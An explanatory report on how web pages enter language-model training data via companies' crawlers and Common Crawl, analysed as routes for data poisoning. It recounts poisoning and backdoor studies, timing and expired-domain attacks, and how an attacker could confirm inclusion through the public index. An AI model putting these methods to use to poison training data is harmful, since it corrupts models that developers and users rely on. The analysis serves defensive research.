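# AI Companies' Own Web Crawlers and Common Crawl as Routes for Poisoned Training Data

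## How web pages reach language-model training data

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. It gains most of this ability in pretraining, the long first stage of development, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's many internal values (its parameters) until the model predicts a very large body of text as well as it can. A shorter stage, post-training, then turns the model into an assistant. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) puts that model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the same range for Claude Opus 5. Both companies used the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*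 (2025), which sets a minimum for what developers disclose. No staff could read more than a small fraction of that much text, and much of it comes from the open web, where anyone can publish.

In data poisoning, an attacker writes or alters training material so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants, for instance by repeating a false claim. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that modern networks tolerate a lot of random error in their data, but that a tiny amount of deliberately designed error can produce mistakes the attacker has chosen.

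If every answer on a page of motoring questions recommended Citroën over Renault, a human visitor would assume an enthusiast had written it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such material in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, using the two car makers as one of three pairs of rivals. They pretrained small models, of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data in which the one-sided answers made up between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent of the tokens. They then compared the probability each model gave to a sentence favouring the promoted brand with the probability it gave to the same sentence with the names swapped, and found a clear bias towards the promoted brand. Post-training on clean data removed much of this bias, especially in larger models. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and the 709-million-parameter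 model kept under 15 per cent. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers put the poison into the data themselves, so the result covers only pages that have already reached the training data. Whether a page gets there depends on decisions by several parties.

### Crawlers, names and addresses

Developers gather web text with crawlers, programs that automatically fetch and store web pages. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes crawlers that collect training data from those that fetch pages during a chat and those that build search engine indexes. A page that an assistant fetches for a user can still become training data if it ends up in chat logs that the company later trains on.

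A program that requests a web page normally sends a user-agent string, a short line of text that names the software. *HTTP Semantics*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for web requests, recommends including this string in every request but doesn't require it. A browser's string gives its name and version. According to OpenAI's documentation, the string for its training crawler contains "GPTBot/1.4" and the address of a page about the crawler. But anyone can send the same string. Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, warns on its *CCBot* page that other crawlers falsely use its crawler's name.

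Site owners who want more certainty check the visitor's IP address, the numerical network address from which the request came. A visitor cannot easily fake this address, because the server sends the page back to it. Some operators publish their crawlers' addresses for comparison. Google also describes a check through the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses. The owner looks up the name attached to the visiting address, confirms that it ends in one of Google's domains, and then checks that the name leads back to the same address. The last step is necessary because whoever controls an address can attach any name to it, but only Google decides which addresses its names lead to.

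A website owner can refuse crawlers with robots.txt, a text file at the top level of the site that lists which crawlers should stay out of which parts. Martijn Koster devised the convention in 1994, and *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, later made it a formal standard. A crawler follows the rules under its own name, or the rules for all crawlers if there are none, and may go anywhere if it finds neither. Under the standard, crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". An owner who wants to enforce them has to block the crawler, and Liu and colleagues describe the usual methods: an error message, a puzzle that tests for a human, or even a page of fake content. Many owners do nothing, sometimes because they don't know they can. Of the 203 professional artists in the same study's survey, 59 per cent had never heard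 of robots.txt. The file also doesn't prevent poisoning by an attacker who runs a website, since that attacker wants the crawler to come.

### One page, from server to model

If the motoring page is on a small website, the site's owner decides what the server sends, and the server can send different content to different visitors. The IETF standard lets it choose a response based on fields in the request, such as the visitor's preferred language, or on the visitor's network address, and sites do this every day for good reasons. If the recommendations are in a comment beneath someone else's article, the owner of that site decides whether strangers can post there at all.

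The crawl operator, which may be the model developer or a third party, decides which pages to fetch. Common Crawl's crawler can find a page by following links from other sites, and it reads the sitemaps (lists of a site's pages) that owners announce, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An owner can therefore make a page easy to find or block a crawler, but cannot make it fetch the page. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that their training crawlers respect robots.txt (Anthropic adds "where appropriate") and do not work around paywalls or human-verification puzzles.

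The operator also decides what to keep. Capturing a page means fetching it and storing a copy, which preserves the page as it stood at that moment. Carlini and colleagues observe that when Wikipedia's moderators undo a malicious edit, a snapshot taken a few minutes earlier still contains it. They contrast snapshots, such as Common Crawl's, with datasets that consist only of a list of web addresses. Each user of such a list downloads the pages again and may receive different content from what its compilers saw.

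The developer, or whoever prepares the dataset, then runs software that extracts plain text from the stored file and discards menus and other boilerplate. The site owner cannot see this step. Graf and colleagues tested whether text from outsiders remains after it. Reader comments mostly did, because they are generally in the file that the server sends, but the content of automatically placed advertisements did not appear in the plain text.

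The developer then filters the documents. One example is the recipe for Dolma 3, an openly published training corpus that the same researchers took as their model. Simple rules remove documents that come from blocklisted addresses, are of unsuitable length, or contain too much repetition or too many symbols. A language classifier keeps only pages it rates as more than 65% likely to be in English. Another classifier scores quality, with a different pass mark for each topic, and a further step removes duplicates. None of these filters checks for a preference between car makers, though the motoring page might fail any of them for other reasons. Some developers may then have a language model rewrite the surviving documents. The steps from extraction to rewriting make up the curation pipeline, and inclusion means that a document survives both capture and curation and appears in the final training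 data. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, only a small minority of comments were included.

The developer mixes what remains with other material. OpenAI lists data from partners and private suppliers, users' conversations (subject to their settings), synthetic data from its own models, and material that it and its vendors create, some of it with experienced professionals. Anthropic has a similar list and adds text from physical works that it acquired. Neither company discloses the proportions; for a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic refers to "a proprietary mix". Adding other sources shrinks a single page's share of the whole, but this may protect against poisoning less than it seems to. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue. Graf and colleagues report that Souly and colleagues (2025) found about 250 poisoned documents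 were enough to create one, regardless of the size of the model or the dataset.

The developer also decides when to train and how old the data can be. The data GPTBot collected for GPT-5.5 runs from about 2018 to December 2025, and the model reached the European market on 23 April 2026. ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, collected pages for Claude Opus 5 until July 2026, the month the model was released. The motoring page's author might therefore wait a few weeks or several years for a model trained on it.

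### Two routes and one kind of attacker

Web pages reach training data by two main routes. A developer can run its own crawler, as OpenAI does with GPTBot, and keep the results to itself, so that it alone controls the pages after collection. It can also use Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive anyone can download. Common Crawl decides which pages to fetch and store, and each developer applies its own filters to the same stored copies. Developers seldom use only one route. OpenAI names both Common Crawl and GPTBot as sources for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic names both Common Crawl and ClaudeBot for Claude Opus 5. A page that misses one route can still reach a model by the other, though a site's refusal of a developer's crawler is sometimes also applied to data collected by others. OpenAI says it takes steps to apply robots.txt rules against GPTBot to the public datasets it uses, where it has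 those rules for the sites.

The attacker assumed here can publish on the web, either on their own website or only where other sites let the public write. They have no access inside any company and cannot break into servers, bribe employees or tamper with network traffic. Graf and colleagues assume a similar attacker, who cannot see a developer's training code, data or finished model and does not know which pages a crawler will visit, but can use filtering tools that developers have released to the public. The attacker in earlier work by Carlini and colleagues is unskilled and short of money, but has a list of the addresses in the dataset because the compilers publish it. An outsider has no such list for a company's private crawl.

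How well a route serves this attacker depends on reach, selectivity and confirmation. Reach is whether the poison gets into a given developer's training data. Selectivity is whether it gets into that developer's data and no one else's, which matters to an attacker who wants to harm one company's model or to keep the poison away from other people who might notice it. Confirmation is whether the attacker can find out that the poison got in. Selectivity requires reach, but a route can have reach without offering selectivity or confirmation.

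If Common Crawl captures the motoring page, and two developers train on the archive and let the page through their filters, its author has reached both. The author has no selectivity, and no confirmation unless something about the data or the models reveals that the page was included. If only GPTBot finds the page and it survives OpenAI's filters, the author has selectivity, perhaps by luck, but can tell from the server's log only that GPTBot visited, not that the page was included in the training data. An author could also have confirmation without selectivity. Dolma 3 is open to inspection, so anyone who finds the page there knows that it was included, but any developer can train on the corpus.

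## Declared crawlers, control tokens and undisclosed collectors

A server's log records the name that each visitor gives. If the motoring page's author finds GPTBot in the log, OpenAI's documentation explains what the visit was for. Other entries are less informative, because Google gathers pages for its Gemini models with the same crawlers that serve its search engine, and some companies' software falsely identifies itself as an ordinary browser. News reports tend to confuse these cases. In October 2026, Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* described Google-Extended as a user agent that crawls websites for Gemini's training material, but it is only a name for site owners to write in robots.txt and has never fetched a page.

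### Crawlers that announce themselves

OpenAI introduced GPTBot in August 2023. It collects content that OpenAI may use to train its foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. Anthropic describes ClaudeBot similarly.

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat a refusal in robots.txt as covering training as well as access. OpenAI takes a rule against GPTBot to mean that it should not train on the site's content. Anthropic takes a rule against ClaudeBot as a signal to exclude the site's future material from its training datasets, which suggests that it can keep copies collected before the refusal. Anthropic also asks owners to repeat the refusal for every subdomain. A newspaper that refuses ClaudeBot only on its main site may therefore leave the crawler free to collect from a reader forum on a subdomain, where strangers can post.

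Refusals also fail when site owners use the wrong crawler name. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues collected 582,281 robots.txt files, starting from a list of the million most popular sites in April 2024. Of these files, 2,746 mentioned "anthropic-ai", a name for which Liu and colleagues found no documentation, and only 66 mentioned ClaudeBot.

The table covers six crawlers that collect, or may collect, training data. The visit counts come from Search Engine Journal (2026), a trade publication for search marketers, which compared a list of AI crawlers with its own server logs in November 2026. Liu and colleagues (2025) read the operators' documentation and tested on their own sites whether the crawlers followed robots.txt.

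| Crawler | Operator | Stated purpose | robots.txt | Published address list | Visits a day to Search Engine Journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Content that may train its models | Operator promises to follow it; crawler did so in tests | Yes | 790 |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Content that could contribute to training | Operator promises to follow it; crawler did so in tests | Yes, but not at the time of Liu and colleagues' study | 2,000 |
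| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | Training or indexing | No stated policy found; crawler followed it in tests | Sources conflict | 5,200 (by name only) |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Improving services, possibly training | Operator promises to follow it; crawler did so in tests | Yes | 43,400 |
| Applebot | Apple | Search indexing, possibly training | Operator promises to follow it; crawler did so in tests | Yes | 7,700 |
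| Bytespider | ByteDance | No documentation found; Liu and colleagues class it as a training crawler | No stated policy found; crawler ignored it in tests | No | 970 (by name only) |

Liu and colleagues recorded that Anthropic published no IP addresses for ClaudeBot, which left site owners with no official list for telling it from an impostor. By November 2026 Anthropic had published a list and stated that a crawler with an address on it comes from Anthropic. Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs* (2026), which covers a February 2026 revision of the documentation, does not mention addresses. Anthropic advises against blocking its crawlers by address, because a crawler that cannot reach a site cannot read its robots.txt file.

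Liu and colleagues recorded that Meta published IP addresses for its crawlers, but Search Engine Journal could not verify an official list in 2026. It therefore identified Meta's crawlers by name alone, so some of the 5,200 visits it counted may have come from impostors.

### Search crawlers and user-triggered fetchers

OpenAI and Anthropic run OAI-SearchBot and Claude-SearchBot for their search indexes, and ChatGPT-User and Claude-User to fetch pages during a chat. Most visits from an AI company are not for training. On Search Engine Journal's site, ChatGPT-User made about 11,100 visits a day and OAI-SearchBot 4,400. GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, made 790, fewer than one in 20 of the three programs' visits. An author who sees OpenAI's addresses in a server log every hour may never have had a visit from GPTBot.

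However, crawlers with separate names do not necessarily collect separate data. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI revised its description of OAI-SearchBot, removing a statement that it did not use the bot to crawl content for training its foundation models. PPC Land, a marketing news site, interpreted the change as a clearer separation of search from training, even though the deleted statement had ruled out training use. OpenAI still says it does not use data from OAI-AdsBot, which checks pages that advertisers submit, to train its foundation models. The revised page also states that if a site allows both OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot, OpenAI may use the results of a single crawl for both search and training.

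So on such a site, a page could enter OpenAI's training collection while the log contains only the search crawler's name. An owner who wants to prevent this can refuse GPTBot, which OpenAI treats as a refusal of training. Liu and colleagues point out that owners can neither enforce nor verify companies' claims that they keep search crawling separate from training.

In the same revision, OpenAI stopped promising that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, saying that a person starts each request. While OpenAI's documentation still promised compliance, Cui and colleagues found that ChatGPT-User fetched pages disallowed in robots.txt on their test server. Anthropic still promises that Claude-User will follow robots.txt.

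### Traffic and refusals

According to PPC Land, GPTBot's share of AI crawling traffic rose from 4.7 per cent in July 2024 to 11.7 per cent in July 2025. The newer figures cover fewer sites or a broader kind of traffic. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, said in June 2026 that bots had overtaken human visitors, but that total includes much non-AI traffic. Search Engine Journal's counts cover a single publication about search engines, which AI companies may visit more or less often than a typical site.

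*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), published in November 2026, reports broader data from ScalePost, a firm that tracked more than 50 publisher properties. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made roughly a billion requests in 30 days, and only 0.15 per cent of these were for robots.txt. The share can be this small without the crawlers neglecting the file, because one copy covers a whole site. It amounts to 1.5 million requests, or up to about 1,000 a day for each property if they were spread evenly, which is plenty for staying up to date. The count doesn't show whether the crawlers then obeyed the file.

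The largest websites are the most likely to refuse AI crawlers. PPC Land reports that 35.7 per cent of the world's top 1,000 websites blocked GPTBot in August 2024, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. In Cui and colleagues' much broader collection, about 2.3 per cent of the robots.txt files mentioned GPTBot. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is wide enough to matter for which pages the crawler collects. There is a fair chance that a comment on a major newspaper's site is closed to AI crawlers, whereas the motoring page is probably on a small site with no rule about them.

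### Control tokens

A site owner can use the Google-Extended token in robots.txt to allow or refuse the use of the site's pages for training future Gemini models. PPC Land reported in June 2026 that the token also covers grounding, in which Google supplies web pages to a model while it composes an answer. Google states that the token has no user-agent string of its own and that existing Google crawlers fetch the pages. Refusing these uses does not affect a site's place in Google Search.

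A site's logs therefore cannot show whether a visit was for Gemini training. If Googlebot, the search crawler, fetches the motoring page, the log entry is the same whether Google puts the page only in its search index or also in Gemini's training data. The purpose of a visit from GoogleOther, another Google crawler, is even less clear. Google's product teams may use it to fetch public content for purposes such as one-off crawls for internal research, and Google does not connect it with any particular product.

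Apple has a similar arrangement, in which Applebot fetches pages and Applebot-Extended is only a control token. Sites that depend on search traffic can hardly block Googlebot or Applebot, so training through a search crawler is difficult to prevent. Liu and colleagues found that even Cloudflare-style filtering services, which stand between a website and its visitors, could not stop Google from using sites for AI training.

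Cloudflare tried to change this in 2026. In July, Lee and Becker announced in the company's *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September any customer who chose to block training would also block crawlers that combine it with search, and they named Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot. According to the Polish report *Google poprze wspólny znacznik robots.txt do blokowania trenowania AI* (2026), the Cloudflare setting has instead used the site's robots.txt since that date to refuse training, through Google-Extended for Google and Applebot-Extended for Apple, while the three companies' crawlers can still index the site for search. Google and Apple have undertaken to respect the refusal, but the setting does not block any of the three crawlers.

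### One refusal for several companies

Until late 2026, a website owner who objected to AI training had to address each company separately. The IETF, which standardised robots.txt, had set up a working group on the problem in January 2025 (*Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers*, IETF, 2025). On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft opt-out that builds on the group's definition of training. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would honour it, according to Rijo's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026).

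Kelley's method leaves the format of robots.txt unchanged. The site owner writes an ordinary group of rules but puts a reserved name for AI training where a crawler's name would normally go. The rules can allow one folder and refuse another. A general rule for all crawlers does not count as a preference about training, and a file without the reserved name expresses none. According to Abu-Fadel, Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition for publisher standards, objects that this in effect permits training unless the publisher opts out.

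The signal covers how companies use a page, but doesn't stop them from fetching it. Once it is in force, a log will be a slightly less reliable guide to what a company trains on, because the company may fetch a page for search and leave it out of its training data. The draft's definition of training covers the use of content to change a generative model's learned parameters, but leaves out models that only classify or rank. A developer could apparently still use a refused page to train the classifier that scores other pages for quality. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* notes that OpenAI speaks of "foundational generative AI training", which sounds narrower than the draft's definition.

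As of November 2026, none of the four companies fully honoured the signal. Anthropic began recognising it on 30 October and is gradually extending this to its services. OpenAI has promised support "in the coming months". Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google aims to start in early 2027. Meta has expressed support for publishers' preferences but has made no commitment. The document is still one person's draft, which the IETF has not endorsed, and it expires on 3 May 2027 unless Kelley renews it.

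Company-specific rules override the shared signal. Anthropic will follow a rule that names ClaudeBot instead of the signal, and Google will treat the signal as a refusal of Google-Extended only if the site owner has not set a separate rule for Google-Extended. An owner can therefore use the signal to refuse everyone and still make an exception for one developer.

The signal matters for poisoning mainly on sites where strangers can post. Once it is in force, the owner of a motoring forum could use one rule to withdraw every comment from four large developers. But the signal does not cover copies the companies already hold. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with publishers, called the proposal "window dressing" and observed that the companies have not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl.

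### Collection that site owners cannot recognise

Bannister's complaint is about collectors that a site owner cannot name. A developer might run a crawler that gives no name or a false one. The developer might instead buy pages from a firm that scraped them, and the site's log would then contain at most that firm's visit. A publisher or platform can also hand over its text directly under a licence, without any crawler visiting the page.

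OpenAI may have collected web data for years before it disclosed its crawler. According to its summary for GPT-5.5, the data that GPTBot collected dates back to about 2018, but the company did not announce GPTBot until August 2023. If the 2018 date refers to when the data was collected, site owners had no documented crawler name to look for or block for about five years.

In the best-known accusation of disguised crawling, Cloudflare said in August 2025 that Perplexity, whose product answers questions from web pages, sent requests that imitated the Chrome browser when sites blocked its declared crawlers. Perplexity denied this, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that its software fetches pages when a user asks for something and does not keep them for training. Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers, so it had a commercial interest in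 the dispute, though that does not settle who was right.

*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that such disguises exist. The researchers set up 20 websites that gave every visiting program its own version of the text. One program might read that a fictional person came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. The researchers then asked 18 commercial chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot consistently repeated details that only one program had received, that program was probably supplying the chatbot.

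Many of the chatbots relied on visitors that identified themselves as ordinary browsers, some of which switched between several browser identities. Chatbots also often repeated text that the websites had given only to search engines' crawlers. A company can therefore obtain a page through a search engine, leaving only the search engine's name in the site owner's log.

The experiment covered pages that chatbots look up while answering, so it shows only that AI companies have access to such sources, not that they train on them. Testing training in the same way would be much harder, because a chatbot can repeat a page from a live search within minutes, whereas text in training data is mixed with trillions of other words and appears, if at all, in a model released months or years later.

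Cui and colleagues looked for text that models had memorised. They took 2,622 sentences from nine categories of website and found that commercial models had memorised 382 of them and openly available models 93. Models sometimes produced nearly the same sentences as articles on sites that refuse AI companies' crawlers, including the American news sites al.com and pennlive.com. This does not prove that the companies crawled these sites in secret, because the text could have come from a crawl before the refusal, from Common Crawl, or from another site that had copied the article. Cui and colleagues also blame the number of parties involved, since site owners who refuse the AI companies' crawlers often overlook the data brokers that supply those companies.

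Lee and Becker give a reason to expect more concealment. Few sites can refuse a search company's crawler without losing search traffic, so a search company that trains on what its crawler collects has an advantage. This gives newer competitors an incentive to be evasive. The incentive is real, though Lee and Becker write for a company that wants crawlers to identify themselves.

None of this evidence shows a developer gathering training pages under a false name in 2026, but the possibility still matters to the comparison. Undisclosed collection can extend an attacker's reach, since blocking GPTBot may not keep a poisoned comment out of OpenAI's data if a supplier has collected it. Confirming that a page was collected also becomes harder, because the site owner may see only an anonymous browser, or nothing. An attacker is likely to find it harder to target a single developer when a supplier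 sells the same pages to more than one.

### What operators leave unpublished

Even the best-documented crawlers come with little information about their behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic publish names, purposes, robots.txt policies and addresses. Their crawler pages leave out most of what an outsider would need to estimate the odds of capture:

- How the crawler chooses pages. Neither company explains whether its crawler favours popular sites, certain subjects or pages with many links to them. The author of a new motoring page has no basis for estimating when, or whether, a first visit will come.
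- How often it returns. OpenAI mentions that its search systems take about 24 hours to adjust to a changed robots.txt file, but gives no interval for GPTBot's visits to pages. The interval matters for text that somebody soon removes. If a malicious edit stays up for one day, a crawler that comes once a week at an arbitrary time has a one-in-seven chance of storing it, and one that comes every 30 days has a one-in-30 chance.
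- Whether it runs scripts. Some sites load readers' comments with a small program that runs in the visitor's browser after the page arrives. A crawler that does not run such programs stores the article without the comments.
- How many pages it takes from one site. Anthropic states that it is careful about how quickly it crawls a domain and honours requests to wait between visits "where appropriate", which limits the pace but not the total. A total would be useful to know. With a cap of 100 pages per site, an attacker who needed 250 documents in the training data would have to place them on at least three sites, even if every one of them survived filtering.
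- What it keeps. In 2023 an OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company removes sources that have paywalls, are known to gather personal information or contain text that breaks its policies. The statement gives no tests or thresholds. The crawler pages also leave open whether the companies store every version of a page or only the latest, and how long they keep each copy.

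## Common Crawl, the shared public archive

Common Crawl publishes much of what OpenAI and Anthropic leave out about their crawlers, including how it chooses pages, when it collects them and how many it will take from one site. Its archive goes back to 2008. Common Crawl's *About* page gives the archive's size as more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) and the staff as about 18 people. The organisation's crawler, CCBot, identifies itself in its requests, follows robots.txt and visits from published IP addresses, so site owners can recognise and block it.

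### How CCBot samples the web

No crawl covers the whole web. In *Common Crawl*, a talk given for the organisation, Nagel (2023) reported that an average monthly crawl held about 3 billion pages, which linked to more than 25 billion different addresses. Common Crawl therefore takes a sample, limiting the number of pages from each registered domain (the part of an address that somebody registers, such as example.com) according to the domain's rank by harmonic centrality.

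Harmonic centrality measures how easily one can reach a domain by following links. Each other domain adds 1 to the score if it links directly, 1/2 if it is two links away, 1/3 if it is three away, and so on, or nothing if no path exists. If ten domains link to the motoring site and 100 others link only to those ten, the site scores 10 + 100/2 = 60. Nagel considers this measure harder to inflate with spam links than PageRank, Google's better-known method. Common Crawl calculates the ranks from three monthly crawls and uses them to guide the next three.

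In 2022 the highest-ranked domains could have up to 35 million addresses in a crawl. A domain ranked below 64 million, or one that CCBot had never seen, could have up to 1,000, on no more than six subdomains. When Allison asked on Common Crawl's mailing list how the selection worked (*URL seeds?*, 2024), Nagel replied that only some weights and thresholds had changed slightly. The lowest limit is well above the roughly 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. But it is only a maximum, and Common Crawl explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it generally archives a randomly selected subset of a site.

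Common Crawl doesn't visit every site each month. It found 119.7 million domains in the links of its June, July and August 2026 crawls, but the August crawl contained pages from 33.1 million, a little over a quarter. Some of the other domains may no longer work. Links from well-connected sites make a visit to the motoring page more likely but don't guarantee one.

Nagel also described how the crawler finds pages to fetch. It took about 4 billion addresses from links in the preceding crawl, a similar number from 20 million sitemaps, and about 1.5 billion from a one-day crawl that started at the home pages of 40 million sites. Common Crawl chose 4 billion of these addresses to fetch and obtained about 3 billion pages. The other fetches failed because of robots.txt refusals, server errors, network faults and breakdowns of its own machines.

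The sampling rules don't keep out bad content, and Common Crawl doesn't claim that they do. In October 2017 CCBot collected 56 million pages, 1.5 per cent of that month's crawl, from a cluster of spam sites on 70,000 domains. Common Crawl then limited the number of subdomains per domain and blocked the worst clusters, which it identifies by looking for low-ranked domains with suspiciously many subdomains or outgoing links. These measures save crawling time. Nagel wrote that spam is part of the web and that "it's ok if some is contained in the data".

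A newspaper's generous crawl limit may not help an attacker who can only post comments. Nagel gave the example of the German weekly *Die Zeit*, whose robots.txt rules for crawlers in general excluded comment threads but not articles. He also noted that significant parts of the web, such as social media, are missing from the archive.

### A crawl a month

CCBot collected the 2.14 billion pages of the August 2026 crawl between 7 and 20 August, and Common Crawl released them on 24 August, according to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). According to the announcements for February, April and June, those crawls started between the 2nd and the 10th of the month, lasted 14 to 17 days and collected between 2.1 and 2.19 billion pages. The October 2026 crawl has 2.16 billion pages by Common Crawl's count. All five are smaller than the October 2025 crawl, which had 2.61 billion pages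 from 38.5 million domains.

In the August crawl, about 0.7 billion pages came from addresses that CCBot had never visited, and about 1.4 billion came from addresses it had. The archive already held 70 billion different addresses by early 2023, and each crawl adds hundreds of millions, so CCBot returned to fewer than 2 per cent of the addresses it knew. It revisits high-ranked sites at a much higher rate, so an author with a small site may wait a long time for the archive to hold a corrected or altered version of a page.

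Common Crawl stores what the server sent without running the page's scripts, so the archive lacks any readers' comments that a site loads with a script. Each record contains the page source, the technical headers that came with it, the date and time to the second, and the server's IP address. CCBot does not store images or style sheets. In 2023 Common Crawl cut off any response longer than one mebibyte, roughly a million characters of plain English. That limit is far above the size of the average page, but it could remove the end of a very long discussion.

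The stored copy can differ from what a local reader sees for innocent reasons. CCBot asks for pages in American English and runs from data centres in Virginia, so a multilingual site may send it the English version. Nagel gave this as one reason English may be overrepresented in the archive, where it made up 46.6 per cent of pages in 2022.

### The public index

Common Crawl spreads the stored pages at random across 100,000 files in each monthly crawl, so it also publishes an index. A user can enter a web address to find out whether a given crawl stored the page and where its record is. The user can then download only that record and read the source exactly as CCBot received it. The service is free, but Common Crawl says it limits the rate of requests because people frequently abuse the service.

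A second version of the index is a table with one row per captured page, including details such as the page's host and language. The table is small enough to query for the entire crawl. A page about a mirror of the archive on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, gives instructions for querying more than 2 billion pages from a laptop. Common Crawl has also introduced warc2zip, which converts its archive files into zip files that ordinary software can open.

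Common Crawl used these tools to analyse 584,107 llms.txt files from its July 2026 crawl. Site owners write these files to guide language models around their sites. A few contained prompt injections, meaning text that tries to give orders to any model that reads it. Anyone can now look up those files, which may be jokes, experiments or real attacks.

The motoring page's author can tell from a server log that CCBot visited, but not whether Common Crawl kept the page. The author can look that up in the index within days of the end of the crawl, and the stored record shows what Common Crawl kept. If the page is missing, the author knows to wait for the next crawl. Nobody outside OpenAI can make these checks for pages that GPTBot visits.

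### Corpora and developers that draw on the archive

Developers can filter the archive themselves or start from a corpus that others have prepared from it. Three of the best-known open corpora, C4, FineWeb and DCLM-baseline, come from Common Crawl, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of online opposition to AI. Most of the web text in Dolma also comes from Common Crawl.

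The corpora cover different amounts of the archive, so a single capture matters more for some than for others. Google built C4 in 2019 from one monthly crawl, and a page that CCBot missed that month could not get in. Hugging Face built FineWeb, first released in 2024, from many monthly crawls and extended it to June 2025, which gave a page many more chances to be included.

The most quoted figures on Common Crawl's importance are several years old. By Common Crawl's account, OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 80 per cent of its training tokens from filtered Common Crawl data. In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation found that at least 64 per cent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had used filtered versions of the archive. Meta's first LLaMA model, released in 2023, was among the users. These figures come from a period when developers wrote more openly about their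 data, and they can't be assumed to hold for current models.

Current developers disclose less. OpenAI and Anthropic name Common Crawl as a source but don't give its share of their training data. *Common Crawl*, part of NVIDIA's software documentation, explains how to use the company's Curator tool to download the archive and extract text for training language models. The documentation shows that the practice is common enough for a large chip supplier to support it, but doesn't identify which models were trained on the archive.

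### Attacks that rely on published lists and schedules

Publishing the details of a dataset can help an attacker. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this with two attacks that relied on information the data's compilers had made public. Neither attack was on Common Crawl.

The first attack targets datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content. LAION-400M and COYO-700M, which developers use to train image models, list the addresses of hundreds of millions of images, along with their captions. Some of the websites that hosted these images have since closed, and their domain names have lapsed. Anyone can buy one of these names and then control what every later downloader receives from its listed addresses. The buyer can't alter the captions, because they are in the published list.

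Carlini and colleagues checked which domains had lapsed, what they would cost and how many listed images each had hosted. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of either dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, for 60 dollars a year. The researchers bought a few of the domains for each of the ten datasets they studied and recorded the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 per cent of the images they controlled and at least half of its requests to their domains were for that dataset. By this strict measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. They sent every visitor a "not found" message instead.

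To see what such control could achieve, they trained an image model on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. The model then mislabelled the target image in 60 per cent of cases. In a second experiment, a safety filter flagged a harmless image as unsuitable for work in about 90 per cent of cases. They tried only ten images for each goal, so the percentages are rough. They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already bought domains for this purpose, and found none.

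Dataset compilers can defend against the attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes in any way. Users then discard any image that doesn't match its hash. Six of the datasets now include hashes, but checking them can mean losing much of the data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, about 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still had the same hash. Most of the others still online had presumably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing.

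Common Crawl's users download stored copies of pages, so it isn't open to this attack. Someone who buys the motoring site's lapsed domain can influence what CCBot finds there in future, but not what the archive already holds.

The second attack needs control of a page for only a short time. Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live site and publishes snapshots of all its articles for them to use. At the time of the study, a new snapshot began on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random time would rarely appear in a snapshot. But the snapshot software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikipedia published the start time and the complete history of edits. The researchers could therefore use earlier snapshots to predict when the software would reach a particular article, usually to within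 about 30 minutes.

The attacker must still make the edit before the software copies the article, but late enough that a volunteer doesn't remove it first. About 32 per cent of the reversions in the researchers' records took more than an hour. Allowing for uncertainty about both the copying and the removal times, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles. The figure was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, with a maximum of 25.3 per cent. They calculated these figures without editing any articles, and assumed that Wikipedia wouldn't block somebody who vandalised thousands of articles in a day. An attacker who targeted only a handful of articles would be less likely to be blocked.

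Copying Wikipedia's articles in random order would remove most of the attacker's advantage. If the copying took 24 hours and volunteers took an average of 2.5 hours to remove a malicious edit, about 89.5 per cent of articles (1 − 2.5/24) would be safe from a single attempt. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it.

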